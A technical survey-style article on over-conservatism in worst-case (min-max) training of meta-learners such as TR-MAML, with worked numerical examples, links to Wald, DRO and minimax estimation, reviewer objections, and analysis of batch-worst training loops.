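# Over-conservatism in worst-case (min-max) training of learners, and the methods used to reduce it

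## What it means to train a learner for its worst task

Min-max training, or worst-case training, is a way of fitting a machine-learning model to many problems at once. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over those problems, where loss is a number that grows with the model's errors. Min-max training minimises the largest loss instead, which protects rare and difficult cases that an average can hide. But the largest loss does not depend on how often a problem occurs, so a single rare or very hard problem can determine the whole solution and leave the model worse at ordinary ones. Researchers call this over-conservatism, and have tried to reduce it by averaging over a share of the worst problems, by limiting how far the worst-case mix of problems may differ from the normal mix, and by comparing the model's result on each problem with the best result achievable on it.

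### Tasks, learners and one gradient step

Much of the argument concerns meta-learning. A task, in this field, is one learning problem that the learner may face, with its own data or environment, and meta-learning means training over many tasks so that the learner adapts quickly to a new one. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, proposed the method on which the debate builds, usually shortened to MAML. It searches for an initialisation: starting parameters $w$ from which a very small amount of training on any task goes a long way. One round runs like this:

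1. Draw a task $i$ and a few examples of it ($K$ examples, in "$K$-shot" learning).
2. Compute the loss $f_i$ on those examples and move the parameters one gradient step downhill, to $w_i' = w - \alpha \nabla f_i(w)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.
3. Draw fresh examples of the same task and measure the loss of the adapted parameters $w_i'$ on them.
4. After doing this for a batch of tasks, shift $w$ so that the losses from step 3 fall.

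We write $F_i(w)$ for the loss in step 3. This loss is computed with the adapted parameters $w_i'$, which depend on the starting point $w$, so step 4 has to differentiate through the gradient step taken in step 2. In a common test problem, each task instance is a sine curve with its own amplitude and phase, and the learner sees five or ten points and has to predict the rest. No single $w$ fits all the curves, but none has to, because the learner adapts to each curve before the loss is measured. A meta-learner does badly on a task when its loss is still high after adapting.

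### The average and the maximum

Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, kept the gradient step and changed how the losses of different tasks combine. Suppose there are $n$ training tasks and task $i$ supplies a fraction $\pi_i$ of the training problems. MAML's objective and the one in their variant, TR-MAML, are then

$$\text{average: } \min_w \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i F_i(w) \qquad\qquad \text{min-max: } \min_w \max_{1 \le i \le n} F_i(w).$$

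The frequencies $\pi_i$ appear on the left but not on the right, so under the maximum, a task that supplies one problem in a million counts the same as one that supplies half of them.

The right-hand objective also depends on how problems are grouped into tasks. Collins and colleagues define a task as a family of similar problems, such as telling apart characters from one alphabet, and $F_i$ as the average loss over that family. Splitting a family into smaller ones can raise the maximum but never lower it, because the family's average loss cannot exceed the largest average among its parts. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple Yet Effective Strategy to Robustify the Meta Learning Paradigm*, write the maximum over every task in the task space. When every possible sine curve is a separate task, this is a stricter requirement than a maximum over a few dozen families.

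There is a second way to write the min-max objective, and most of the later theory uses it. Let $p = (p_1, \dots, p_n)$ be a list of task weights, none negative and together adding up to one. The set of all such lists is the probability simplex, $\Delta_n$. Then

$$\max_{i} F_i(w) = \max_{p \in \Delta_n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i F_i(w).$$

Minimising the loss on the worst task is the same as minimising the average loss under the worst possible mix of tasks. This is because no weighted average of the losses can be larger than the largest of them, and putting all the weight on the worst task reaches that largest value. The maximising side of this problem is usually called the adversary, but in practice it is a procedure that reweights tasks to raise the learner's loss.

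For a fixed learner, the adversary does best at a corner of the simplex, with all the weight on one task (unless several tie for worst). This changes when the learner responds to the weights. Suppose two tasks have losses $w^2$ and $(1-w)^2$, leaving out the adaptation step for simplicity. At $w = 0.2$ the losses are 0.04 and 0.64, so the adversary puts all the weight on the second task. If the learner then trained on that task alone, it would move to $w = 1$, where the first task has a loss of 1, and the adversary would shift all the weight to the first task. The two can settle only at $w = 0.5$, where both losses are 0.25 and the adversary cannot gain by changing the weights. The learner stays there only if the weights are equal, because its best response to a weight of $p_2$ on the second task is $w = p_2$.

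More generally, at a solution of the game, every task with positive weight has a loss equal to the maximum, and easier tasks get no weight. *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (2021) proves that, for data divided into groups and under its assumptions, the optimal mixture gives every group some weight and makes all the group losses equal. A solution can put all the weight on one task only if that task remains the worst even for a learner fitted to it alone.

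Under some conditions, these spread-out weights can be read as a different mix of tasks for average training. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) proves that if the losses are convex (bowl-shaped) in the parameters, and the sets of permitted parameters and distributions are convex and compact, then the min-max solution also minimises the average loss under some fixed reweighting of the data. One can then ask how unusual that mix is. The result does not carry over to neural networks, whose losses are not convex. It can also fail for MAML even with convex losses, because, as Collins and colleagues point out, a convex $f_i$ can produce a non-convex $F_i$. Their example is $f(w) = 1/w$ for positive $w$. After one gradient step, that loss becomes $w^2/(w^3 + \alpha)$, which rises from zero to a peak and then falls.

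### Why anyone trains this way

A learner can have excellent average accuracy and still fail badly on one task. Collins and colleagues showed this on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. Each alphabet counted as a task, and each problem asked the learner to tell apart $N$ characters from one alphabet. Larger alphabets yield far more such problems. An alphabet of 40 characters has ten times as many combinations as one of 26 when $N = 5$, and about 600,000 times as many when $N = 20$. Ordinary MAML sampled problems in these proportions. With $N = 20$ and one example per character, its average accuracy on the training alphabets, weighted by frequency, was 99.2 per cent, but its accuracy on the worst one was 33.9 per cent. Such a failure may not matter for obscure scripts, but it is hard to excuse in fingerprint recognition for security systems or face recognition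 across demographic groups, the applications Collins and colleagues had in mind, even when the group affected is small.

Their other reason is that the mix of tasks may change after training. If the new mix has weights $a$ in the simplex, the learner's average loss becomes $\sum_i a_i F_i(w)$, which cannot exceed $\max_i F_i(w)$. A low worst-task loss therefore guarantees a low average loss under any reweighting of the training tasks. Collins and colleagues extend this guarantee, with an allowance for having seen only finitely many examples, to new tasks whose distribution is a mixture of the training tasks' distributions. The guarantee does not cover other new tasks, and a min-max learner may do well or badly on them.

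### From Wald to distributionally robust optimisation

Sniedovich's *Wald's Mighty Maximin* traces this idea to Johann Heinrich Lambert, who in the eighteenth century stated the principle of making the largest error in a land survey as small as possible, but admitted that he did not know how to apply it in general. The statistician Abraham Wald gave it its modern form. According to the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences' *Abraham Wald* (2008), his 1939 paper introduced both the minimisation of maximum risk, where risk means expected loss, and the "least favorable" prior distribution. The half-and-half weights in the two-task game above are such a distribution. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, proved under weak conditions that minimax solutions exist, using results about two-person games in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

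Engineers and operations researchers began using the worst case for planning. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace robust optimisation to a 1973 proposal by Soyster, which drew little attention until the late 1990s. Soyster replaced the probabilities of uncertain quantities with an uncertainty set, a list of values they might take, and sought the decision that does best against the worst value in the set. Kuhn and colleagues report that this method can be "overly conservative" in practice because it treats every value in the set alike and considers only the worst. That concern led researchers to distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO, in which the adversary chooses a probability distribution from an uncertainty set and the decision maker minimises the expected loss under it. Herbert Scarf had already solved a problem of this kind in 1958,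 for a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand.

The size of the set determines how cautious DRO is. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that DRO reduces to minimising the ordinary expected loss if the set contains only the true distribution, and to robust optimisation if the set contains every distribution on the possible values. TR-MAML lets its adversary use the whole simplex, so it is a form of robust optimisation, the approach that prompted the complaints in operations research, even though its formula contains probabilities.

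### When caution becomes over-conservative

A min-max learner gives up some average performance almost by definition, so a fall in the average is not yet a fault. The word over-conservative applies when the learner gives up much performance on common tasks for a small or improbable gain on the worst ones. Both sides of that bargain can be measured. Let $w_{\text{avg}}$ be the solution of average training and $w_{\text{mm}}$ the solution of min-max training. The price is the rise in average loss, and the gain is the fall in worst loss:

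$$\text{price} = \sum_i \pi_i \big[F_i(w_{\text{mm}}) - F_i(w_{\text{avg}})\big], \qquad \text{gain} = \max_i F_i(w_{\text{avg}}) - \max_i F_i(w_{\text{mm}}).$$

Neither can be negative if both learners solve their training problems exactly. On fresh tasks, or with imperfect training, either can be.

Sniedovich gives a deliberately extreme example that uses payoffs instead of losses. One decision pays 3 in each of ten scenarios. Another pays 2 in one scenario and between 100 and 900 in the rest, for an average of 450.2. The worst-case rule selects the first, giving up about 447 units of average payoff to raise the minimum by one. Another of his examples is harder to judge. Full protection of a public facility against natural disasters costs 12 million dollars in every scenario, while no protection costs between nothing and 16 million, or 6.4 million on average if all five scenarios are equally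 likely. Sniedovich compares paying such an extra cost to buying insurance. Whether it is too high depends on how likely the 16-million scenario is, which the worst-case rule does not take into account.

Training for the worst task can also do little harm to average performance. In the five-example sine-curve test of Collins and colleagues, TR-MAML cut the worst task's mean squared error from 3.89 to 2.82, while the average error rose from 1.02 to 1.09. That rise is smaller than the margin of error on either average, so the result is not over-conservative in any useful sense.

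Average loss and worst loss don't show how a learner does across its harder tasks as a group. The tail loss, known in finance as conditional value-at-risk or CVaR, measures this by taking the mean loss over a chosen fraction of the worst tasks, called the tail share. Suppose that min-max training on 100 equally common tasks lowers the worst loss from 10 to 9 but raises the next 29 losses from 2 to 8. The mean over the worst 30 tasks rises from about 2.3 to 8.0, so the learner has become far less safe in any ordinary sense, even though its worst loss has improved. Wang and colleagues report average, worst and tail loss side by side, with a tail share of 30 per cent for sine curves and 50 per cent for image classification. The tail loss also helps with noise, since the worst loss can depend on a single task. In the sine-curve test, the margin of error on MAML's worst loss was eight times the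 margin on its average loss.

Another reason to report the average is that several models can share the same smallest possible worst-group error and still differ in overall error (*Minimax Group Fairness*, 2020). A search that minimises only the worst loss can therefore select a model with a higher overall error than necessary. Some methods avoid this by limiting either the worst-case or the average loss and minimising the other. Hodges and Lehmann, according to Sniedovich, suggested in 1952 allowing the maximum risk to exceed its minimum by a set amount and minimising average risk within that allowance. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (2026) does the reverse when choosing system prompts, the standing instructions for a language model. It minimises the worst expected loss over combinations of quality measure and evaluation group, while keeping the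 mean loss close to what selection by average would give.

Wang and colleagues object that min-max meta-learning methods like TR-MAML "might result in a highly conservative solution", and that the worst case happens only with "an incredibly lower chance". *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (2020) mentions a similar criticism from fairness research, that the min-max approach concentrates too much on a single group. The objection from Wang and colleagues depends on how likely the worst case is. Wald's rule was made for a decision maker who knows which states are possible but not how likely they are. A meta-learner usually has at least the training frequencies, which the min-max objective ignores. Ignoring them is sensible if they are likely to mislead, but it wastes information if they are roughly right. The objection also covers only worst cases that almost never happen, so it doesn't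 apply to a worst task that makes up a fifth of what the learner will meet, however much training for that task lowers average performance.

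## How one rare or hard task comes to decide the solution

Take a hundred tasks that occur equally often. Ninety-nine of them have the loss $w^2$ and the last one has the loss $(1-w)^2$, again leaving out the adaptation step. A learner does best at $w = 0$ on the ninety-nine common tasks and at $w = 1$ on the rare one, but it has only one number to set. Average training minimises

$$0.99\,w^2 + 0.01\,(1-w)^2.$$

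The slope of this expression is $1.98w - 0.02(1-w)$, which is zero at $w = 0.01$. Min-max training instead minimises the larger of $w^2$ and $(1-w)^2$, as in the earlier two-task game, so the solution is again $w = 0.5$, where the two curves cross.

| $w$ | Loss on each common task | Loss on the rare task | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (average training) | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.018 |
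| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.094 |
| 0.5 (min-max training) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Min-max training cuts the worst loss about fourfold, from 0.98 to 0.25, but raises the average loss about 25-fold. The reduction in the worst loss (0.73) is larger in absolute terms than the increase in the average (0.24), but it occurs on only one problem in a hundred, while the increase is already averaged over everything the learner meets.

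The middle rows show where most of the increase in average loss occurs. Raising $w$ from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers the worst loss by 0.17 and raises the average loss by only 0.008. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers the worst loss by 0.24 but raises the average loss by 0.156, about 14 times as much per unit of reduction in the worst loss. Min-max training makes both changes because any fall in the maximum improves its objective, whatever happens to the average.

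### How much the adversary inflates the rare task

As in the two-task game, the learner stays at $w = 0.5$ only if the adversary puts 50 per cent of its weight on the rare task, although that task makes up 1 per cent of the problems. A task's amplification is the adversary's weight on it divided by its true frequency. The rare task has an amplification of 50, and each common task has one of about a half.

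Min-max training therefore gives the same learner that average training would give if the rare task made up half of all problems. The rare task's share does not have to rise that far for min-max training to give the lower expected loss. If the share rises to $r$, the average-trained learner has an expected loss of $0.0001 + 0.98r$, while the min-max learner has 0.25 at any share. The two are equal at $r = 0.255$, so the rare task has to become about 25 times as common before min-max training does better.

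The same analysis applies when the number of tasks isn't a hundred. Let the rare task have frequency $\pi$. Average training sets $w = \pi$, with an average loss of $\pi(1-\pi)$. Min-max training sets $w = 0.5$ for every $\pi$, which raises the average loss by $(0.5 - \pi)^2$ and gives an amplification of $1/(2\pi)$. For a task that supplies one problem in a million, the amplification is 500,000. For a task that supplies a fifth of all problems, it is 2.5. In that case, min-max training raises the average loss from 0.16 to 0.25 but lowers the worst loss from 0.64 to 0.25, which many people would accept.

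### Why easy tasks stay mediocre

At $w = 0.5$ all hundred losses are equal. Collins and colleagues present this as a merit of TR-MAML, because the objective favours a solution that performs similarly on all the training tasks instead of disregarding some. One of the paper's NeurIPS 2020 reviewers saw a drawback. The reviewer wrote that once the loss on an easy task falls below the loss on a hard one, training under this objective returns to the hard task. The loss on the easy task can therefore never fall much below the loss on the hard one, even though the model could learn the easy task well. The reviewer suspected that this was why TR-MAML had a higher mean error than MAML on the sine curves.

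Min-max training levels losses only among the tasks that carry weight at the solution. An easy task can end up with a much lower loss if whatever helps the hard task also helps it, but improving the easy task further doesn't lower the maximum loss. Suppose a learner has two numbers to set, $u$ and $v$, and faces two tasks with losses $u^2$ and $0.25 + v^2$. The tasks don't compete, and $u = v = 0$ is best for both. Yet with $v = 0$, any $u$ between $-0.5$ and $0.5$ gives the same maximum of 0.25, so a min-max learner may stop with a loss of 0.25 on a task it could have solved perfectly. Average training would set $u$ to zero. An easy task's loss can therefore stay high either because the task conflicts with a harder one, as in the hundred-task example, or because reducing that loss wouldn't change the maximum.

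### An exact case: estimating the bias of a coin

Statisticians found an exact solution to a version of this conflict long before meta-learning. Someone tosses a coin $n$ times, counts $X$ heads, and estimates the probability $p$ of heads. The loss is the squared error of the estimate, and the risk is the expected loss over repeated sets of $n$ tosses. Each possible $p$ corresponds to a task and the estimation rule to the learner, since the same rule has to be used for every $p$.

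The obvious rule is the observed share, $X/n$. Its risk is $p(1-p)/n$, which is zero for a coin that always lands the same way and largest for a fair coin. Hoff (2013), in *Minimax estimation*, derives the rule with the smallest maximum risk. With $n = 100$, it is

$$\hat p = \frac{X + 5}{110}.$$

This is what $X/n$ would become if someone had added ten imaginary tosses, five of them heads. Its risk is the variance plus the squared bias:

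$$\frac{100\,p(1-p) + (5 - 10p)^2}{110^2} = \frac{25}{12100} = \frac{1}{484}.$$

All the terms in $p$ cancel, so the minimax rule has the same risk, about 0.0021, for every coin. For a fair coin, this is 17 per cent lower than the risk of $X/n$, which is 0.0025. For a coin with $p = 0.01$, it is about 21 times the risk of $X/n$. A single head in a hundred tosses gives an estimate of 5.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The minimax rule has a lower risk than $X/n$ only for $p$ between about 0.29 and 0.71. If every $p$ is equally likely, its average risk is 24 per cent higher than that of $X/n$.

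The ten imaginary tosses come from a prior: the rule is the Bayes rule for Beta(5,5), so it has the lowest average risk when $p$ is drawn from that distribution. Beta(5,5) is a bell-shaped curve centred on one half, with about 82 per cent of its weight on the range where the minimax rule beats $X/n$. Statisticians call it a least favourable prior because the lowest achievable average risk is at least as high under it as under any other prior. The rule is minimax because any rule's maximum risk is at least as large as its average risk under Beta(5,5), and no rule has a lower average under that prior than the Bayes rule. Since the Bayes rule's risk is 1/484 for every $p$, its maximum equals its average, and no other rule can have a lower maximum.

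Beta(5,5) thus plays the same role for the coin as the half-and-half weights do for the hundred tasks. Relative to a population in which all values of $p$ are equally common, its amplification is about 2.5 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.04 at $p = 0.1$. Real values of $p$ need not follow this distribution. A factory that estimates defect rates near 1 per cent would lose accuracy in order to guard against rates near 50 per cent, which it never meets.

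Hoff notes that the range of $p$ in which the minimax rule has lower risk than $X/n$ shrinks as $n$ grows. At 10,000 tosses, that range is only about 0.43 to 0.57. The minimax rule's risk is just 2 per cent lower than that of $X/n$ for a fair coin, but about 25 times as high at $p = 0.01$. Both risks are tiny with this many tosses, so the choice hardly matters in absolute terms.

The result also depends on how the loss is scaled. If the squared error is divided by $p(1-p)$, then $X/n$ has the same risk for every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, so the fair coin is no longer the worst case. Hoff shows that $X/n$ is then minimax. Scaling also matters in the sine-curve test of Collins and colleagues, whose training set resembles the hundred-task example, with 95 tasks of amplitude up to 1.05 and five of amplitude close to 5. A learner that predicts zero everywhere has a mean squared error of about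 0.5 on a curve of amplitude 1 and 12.5 on a curve of amplitude 5. The second error is 25 times as large, but the two are equal when each is divided by the squared amplitude.

For most problems nobody can write down the least favourable prior, but a computer can search for it. Luedtke, Chung and Sofrygin (2020), in *Adversarial Monte Carlo Meta-Learning of Optimal Prediction Procedures*, set up a game between Nature, which picks a prior over regression problems, and a Predictor, a neural network that receives a data set from one of those problems and predicts new outcomes. Gradient steps update both players in turn. MAML requires the distribution over tasks to be fixed beforehand, whereas this method lets Nature choose it from a permitted collection of priors. Training is ordinary Bayesian if the collection contains a single prior and minimax if it contains every prior. Luedtke and colleagues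 aim for the cases in between, which statisticians call Γ-minimax. They measure the Predictor's error against the true average outcome rather than the noisy one, so that noise does not count as error, and divide the result by the variance of the noise.

### A loss that no learner can remove

A task's irreducible loss is the loss that even the best learner for that task would have. It can be above zero because labels are wrong, measurements are noisy, or the inputs don't contain enough information to determine the answer. It was zero in the examples so far, except in the task with loss $0.25 + v^2$. Setting $w = 1$ solves the rare task, and always answering $p$ is perfect for the coin with that $p$.

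If the rare task has an extra loss of 5 that nothing can remove, its loss becomes $5 + (1-w)^2$. This adds a constant 0.05 to the average loss, so the best $w$ under average training is still 0.01. Under min-max training, the rare task is now the worst at every $w$ between 0 and 1, and the only way to lower the maximum is to lower $(1-w)^2$. The learner therefore ends at $w = 1$, with a loss of 1 on every common task. Compared with average training, this raises the average loss from 0.06 to 1.04 and lowers the worst loss from 5.98 to 5, or by 16 per cent. The adversary puts all its weight on the rare task, an amplification of 100, which is the highest possible for a task of this frequency.

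A much smaller extra loss also moves the solution, even though training cannot reduce that loss. If the extra loss is $c$, between 0 and 1, the two curves cross at $w = (1+c)/2$. A loss of 0.5 therefore moves the solution from 0.5 to 0.75, and if $c$ is 1 or more, the learner trains for the rare task alone.

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) proves the same point with two data sources. One always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The learner must predict both with a single number and may choose only 0.3 or 0.6. Choosing 0.3 gives an expected squared loss of 0.04 on the constant source and 0.29 on the random one, while choosing 0.6 gives 0.25 and 0.26. Min-max training picks 0.6, which lowers the loss on the random source by 0.03 but raises it on the constant source by 0.21. No prediction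 can bring the random source's loss below 0.25. If the learner could choose any number, min-max training would pick 0.5, the best prediction for the random source, and the constant source would have no influence on the answer.

For squared error the split between the two kinds of loss is exact. Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, write the expected loss of a predictor $h$ as

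$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h(X) - Y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(h(X) - h_0(X))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big],$$

where $h_0(X)$ is the true average of the outcome $Y$ for the input $X$. The first term measures how far the predictor is from the truth. The second is noise, which no choice of $h$ changes. With a single distribution one can ignore it, and this is why minimising the loss on noisy labels works in the first place. With several distributions the noise differs from one to the next, and it can determine which of them counts as the worst.

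Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, give a medical example that doesn't involve bad labels, in which patients have had different combinations of tests. They prove that if two groups come from the same population and one has had additional tests, its best achievable loss is no higher than the other's, provided its model can ignore the additional tests. Usually it is lower, so an adversary that compares raw losses tends to shift weight to the patients with few tests, about whom there may be nothing more to learn, and away from patients for whom the model could still improve. A group's regret is its loss minus its best achievable loss. Konti and colleagues point out that replacing loss with regret only shifts the average objective by a constant, but can change the solution when an adversary sets the weights. In the hundred-task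 example, using regret would remove the effect of the extra 5, but it would bring the learner back to $w = 0.5$, not to 0.01, because the tasks still conflict.

The harm from noise also depends on how far the adversary can move the data distribution. Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, study least-squares regression with a limit on that distance. As the limit goes to zero, DRO's excess over the best achievable loss shrinks at the best possible rate. At a fixed limit, they prove that DRO is in some cases worse than the best method by a factor that depends on the problem's dimension.

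### The objections to TR-MAML

Another NeurIPS reviewer called the objective of Collins and colleagues "brittle" instead of robust, because one outlying or "too hard" task would make the whole exercise pointless. Differences in the tasks' Bayes error would be enough to cause this, even if nobody planted a malicious task. Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach, which makes it the irreducible loss in classification. After the discussion, the reviewer still found the case for using the maximum unconvincing without stronger assumptions about the tasks.

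The meta-review, which weighs the reviewers' opinions, lists the same concern about the paper by Collins and colleagues: when tasks vary in difficulty, the maximum will depend solely on the hardest one. The meta-reviewer didn't consider this a reason to reject the paper, but urged its authors to discuss settings in which the maximum might not have the desired effect.

The meta-reviewer's "solely" is accurate only for some sets of tasks. In the original hundred-task example, the adversary puts half of its weight on the common tasks. It puts none on them when the rare task has an irreducible loss of 1 or more, and in that case "solely" is accurate.

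In the published version, Collins and colleagues concede that average performance might suffer if some tasks are "sufficiently outlying", and that the choice of model should depend on how people will use it. They also say that their method is not robust against adversarial tasks, and suggest taking the worst case over only the proportion of tasks known to be sound. That would require estimating the proportion and distinguishing corrupted tasks from those that are merely hard.

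The distinction matters because, when the rare task's data is corrupted, min-max training doesn't improve even that task. Suppose the rare task in the hundred-task example is really like the others, with its best solution at $w = 0$, and only faulty labels make its loss look like $(1-w)^2$. The min-max learner then does worse on the common tasks and on the rare one as well. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016) warn in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* that one outlier is enough to make the min-max solution meaningless. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), on training one model from several teacher models, also describes outliers as a known weakness of DRO because they tend to dominate the worst case.

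### When one learner can solve every task

The conflict between tasks disappears if some $w$ has zero loss on every task, which is a strong condition. That $w$ minimises both the average and the maximum loss, and any other minimiser of either must also have zero loss on every task. No task's loss then has to rise to lower another's, and no task can dominate the maximum through irreducible loss, because that loss is zero for every task. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler make this observation about the minimisers for training examples, and it applies equally to tasks.

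Under that condition worst-case training has advantages, because learners rarely reach the exact minimum. An average error below 1 per cent on a thousand examples allows up to nine mistakes, all of which may fall on the same rare kind of case. If each prediction is simply right or wrong, a worst-case error below 100 per cent means no mistakes at all. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler give conditions under which a handful of rare examples is enough to learn the rare cases, provided that the learner gets those examples right.

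Focusing on the worst examples can also make training faster. When a straight boundary separates the data, a simple online learner makes at most $C$ mistakes, however long it trains. With $m$ examples, the procedure of Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler needs on the order of $m + C$ steps, up to logarithmic factors, to find a set of classifiers whose majority vote makes no mistakes. By their account, ordinary stochastic gradient descent needs on the order of $mC$ steps.

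The reviewer who called TR-MAML brittle knew this defence, but objected that it concerns examples from one distribution and mostly cases where even the maximum loss can be zero. The reviewer thought the problems seemed far bigger across separate tasks. Meta-learning can reduce them because the learner adapts before its loss is measured. In the hundred-task example, one exact gradient step with step size $\alpha$ multiplies every loss by $(1-2\alpha)^2$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the step reaches each task's optimum from any starting point, so every loss is zero and the choice between average and maximum no longer matters. At $\alpha = 0.1$, every loss shrinks to 64 per cent of its former size, but average training still chooses 0.01 and min-max training still chooses 0.5. The absolute increase in average loss from using min-max training is therefore smaller, but the average loss is still about 25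 times as high as under average training.

A few-shot learner often cannot reach zero loss, even after adapting to a task. Five noiseless points may be enough to identify a sine curve for a learner trained on sine curves, but a single handwritten example of a character often leaves it unclear which strokes matter. In that case, even the best learner will have some loss on new drawings of the character, and more in alphabets whose characters look alike.

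## How training loops find the worst task, and what taking the worst in a batch does

No training loop computes the true maximum over a large task space, because it would have to adapt the learner to every task and measure the loss that remains. For sine curves, Collins and colleagues evaluated one model on their 100 training tasks by adapting it to 5,000 curves, about 50 per task. Doing that at each of their 70,000 training steps would take 350 million adaptations, 200 times as many as their training used. The result would still be an estimate, since the worst curve might lie between the sampled ones.

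Training loops approximate the search for the worst task. Some keep a weight for every task and raise it when the task's loss is high. Others draw a random batch of tasks and train only on the one with the highest loss. We call this batch-worst training. The two procedures can produce very different learners.

### Keeping a weight for every task

TR-MAML keeps weights. It begins with arbitrary parameters $w$ and an equal weight, $p_i = 1/n$, on each of the $n$ tasks. One step runs like this:

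1. Draw $C$ different tasks uniformly from the list, whatever their frequencies, and one problem from each.
2. Adapt to each problem and measure the loss afterwards, as in MAML.
3. Move $w$ downhill on the sum of these losses, after multiplying each one by $p_i\,n/C$.
4. Add $\eta_p\,(n/C)$ times its loss to the weight of each task in the batch, where $\eta_p$ is a small step size.
5. Return the weights to the simplex by subtracting the same amount from all of them, setting any that would become negative to zero, so that they again add up to one.

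The factor $n/C$ makes up for the tasks outside the batch, so on average the gradients equal those computed from all $n$ tasks. Every task in the batch contributes to the change in $w$, and a high loss gives a task more influence over later steps, but the algorithm never selects a worst task.

The weights change slowly. As long as no weight is zero, a task's weight rises on average by $\eta_p$ times the gap between its loss and the mean loss over the list. Collins and colleagues used $\eta_p = 0.0001$ for five-example sine curves. At that rate, if the learner in the hundred-task example always moves to its best response, the rare task's weight grows from 0.01 to about 0.10 after 1,000 steps, 0.32 after 5,000 and 0.43 after 10,000, and is very close to 0.5 well before step 70,000. For the 20-character Omniglot problems, they used a rate of 0.00001 and 60,000 steps, which would raise the rare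 task's weight only to 0.35. A run with a small step size can therefore end before the adversary reaches its worst mix, which leaves the learner less conservative than the min-max objective implies.

Uniform sampling differs from average training even before the adversary changes the task weights. On Omniglot, MAML's sampling favoured large alphabets, while TR-MAML drew each alphabet equally often. This alone gives the small alphabets much more influence on training. Comparing MAML with TR-MAML therefore does not separate the effect of equal sampling from the effect of the adversary.

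Collins and colleagues prove how fast the procedure converges when every $F_i$ is convex. They average $w$ and $p$ over all the steps and measure the duality gap, which is the averaged learner's loss under its worst mix of tasks minus the lowest loss any learner could have under the averaged weights. The gap is zero only at a solution of the game. Reducing it to $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ gradient evaluations, the best possible rate for problems of this kind.

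Without convexity the guarantee is weaker. On the order of $\max(1/\epsilon^5, 1/\delta^5)$ evaluations are enough to reach a point where the slope in $w$ is at most $\epsilon$ and the weights are within $\delta$ of the worst mix for that $w$, but $w$ can still be far from the best choice. Halving both tolerances multiplies the bound by 32, compared with 4 in the convex case. The non-convex guarantee also applies to a step picked at random from the whole run, whereas Collins and colleagues evaluated the most recent model in their Omniglot experiments.

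Keeping a weight for each task requires a list of tasks, but sine curves vary continuously in amplitude and phase. Collins and colleagues therefore divided the amplitudes into 490 bins of width 0.01, treated each bin as a task, and used 100 of the bins for training. They did not divide the phase because it had little effect on difficulty, so each weight applies to an average over all phases.

Finer bins would come closer to a maximum over individual curves, but the loop would reach each bin less often. With 100 bins and a batch of 25, it reaches each bin once every four steps. Dividing the phase into 100 bins too would produce 10,000 tasks, and the loop would reach each one once every 400 steps. The convex guarantee would also require more steps, with the number growing roughly as $n^2$ when $n$ is much larger than the batch. Some methods avoid bins by having the adversary generate tasks.

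### What the worst task in a batch optimises

Batch-worst training doesn't need a list of tasks. The loop draws $B$ tasks at their natural frequencies, adapts to each, takes a gradient step on the one with the highest loss, and draws a new batch. It keeps no record of earlier losses. This procedure minimises a different objective from min-max training, and we can write that objective down exactly.

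Rank the tasks from easiest to hardest for the current learner. Let $u$ be a task's rank, between 0 and 1, and $Q(u)$ the loss at that rank. The rank of a randomly drawn task is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The probability that all $B$ draws rank below $u$ is therefore $u^B$, and the highest rank in the batch has density $B u^{B-1}$. The expected loss of the worst task in the batch is

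$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell_1, \dots, \ell_B)\big] = \int_0^1 B\,u^{B-1}\,Q(u)\,du.$$

Except when tasks tie for the worst loss, the gradient of the worst task's loss is on average the gradient of this quantity, so batch-worst training minimises it. With $B = 1$ it is the average loss, and as $B$ grows it approaches the maximum loss.

The factor $B u^{B-1}$ is the amplification at rank $u$. It peaks at $B$ when $u = 1$, so a batch of 25 can amplify a task at most 25 times. With that batch size, the hardest tenth of tasks gets 93 per cent of the weight, and every task below about the 87th percentile gets less than its natural share. The 25-fold limit holds only if the loop draws tasks at their true frequencies. Drawing uniformly from a list would amplify the rare tasks before the loop compared any losses.

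The cap exists because the loop cannot train on a task it has not drawn. A task that makes up 0.1 per cent of problems appears in 2.5 per cent of batches of 25 and in 9.5 per cent of batches of 100. A task that makes up one problem in a million would appear about twice in 70,000 batches of 25. Under the true min-max objective, that same task could receive half or more of the adversary's weight.

In the hundred-task example, the rare task has the highest loss whenever $w$ is below 0.5, so batch-worst training selects it whenever it is in the batch. This happens with probability $q = 1 - 0.99^B$. The objective is therefore $(1-q)w^2 + q(1-w)^2$, which is minimized at $w = q$ if $q$ is below 0.5. Above $w = 0.5$, the common tasks have the higher loss, so training does not push $w$ past 0.5.

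| Batch size $B$ | Solution $w$ | Amplification of the rare task | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average training) | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.049 | 4.9 | 0.011 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 9.6 | 0.017 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.22 | 22 | 0.055 | 0.61 |
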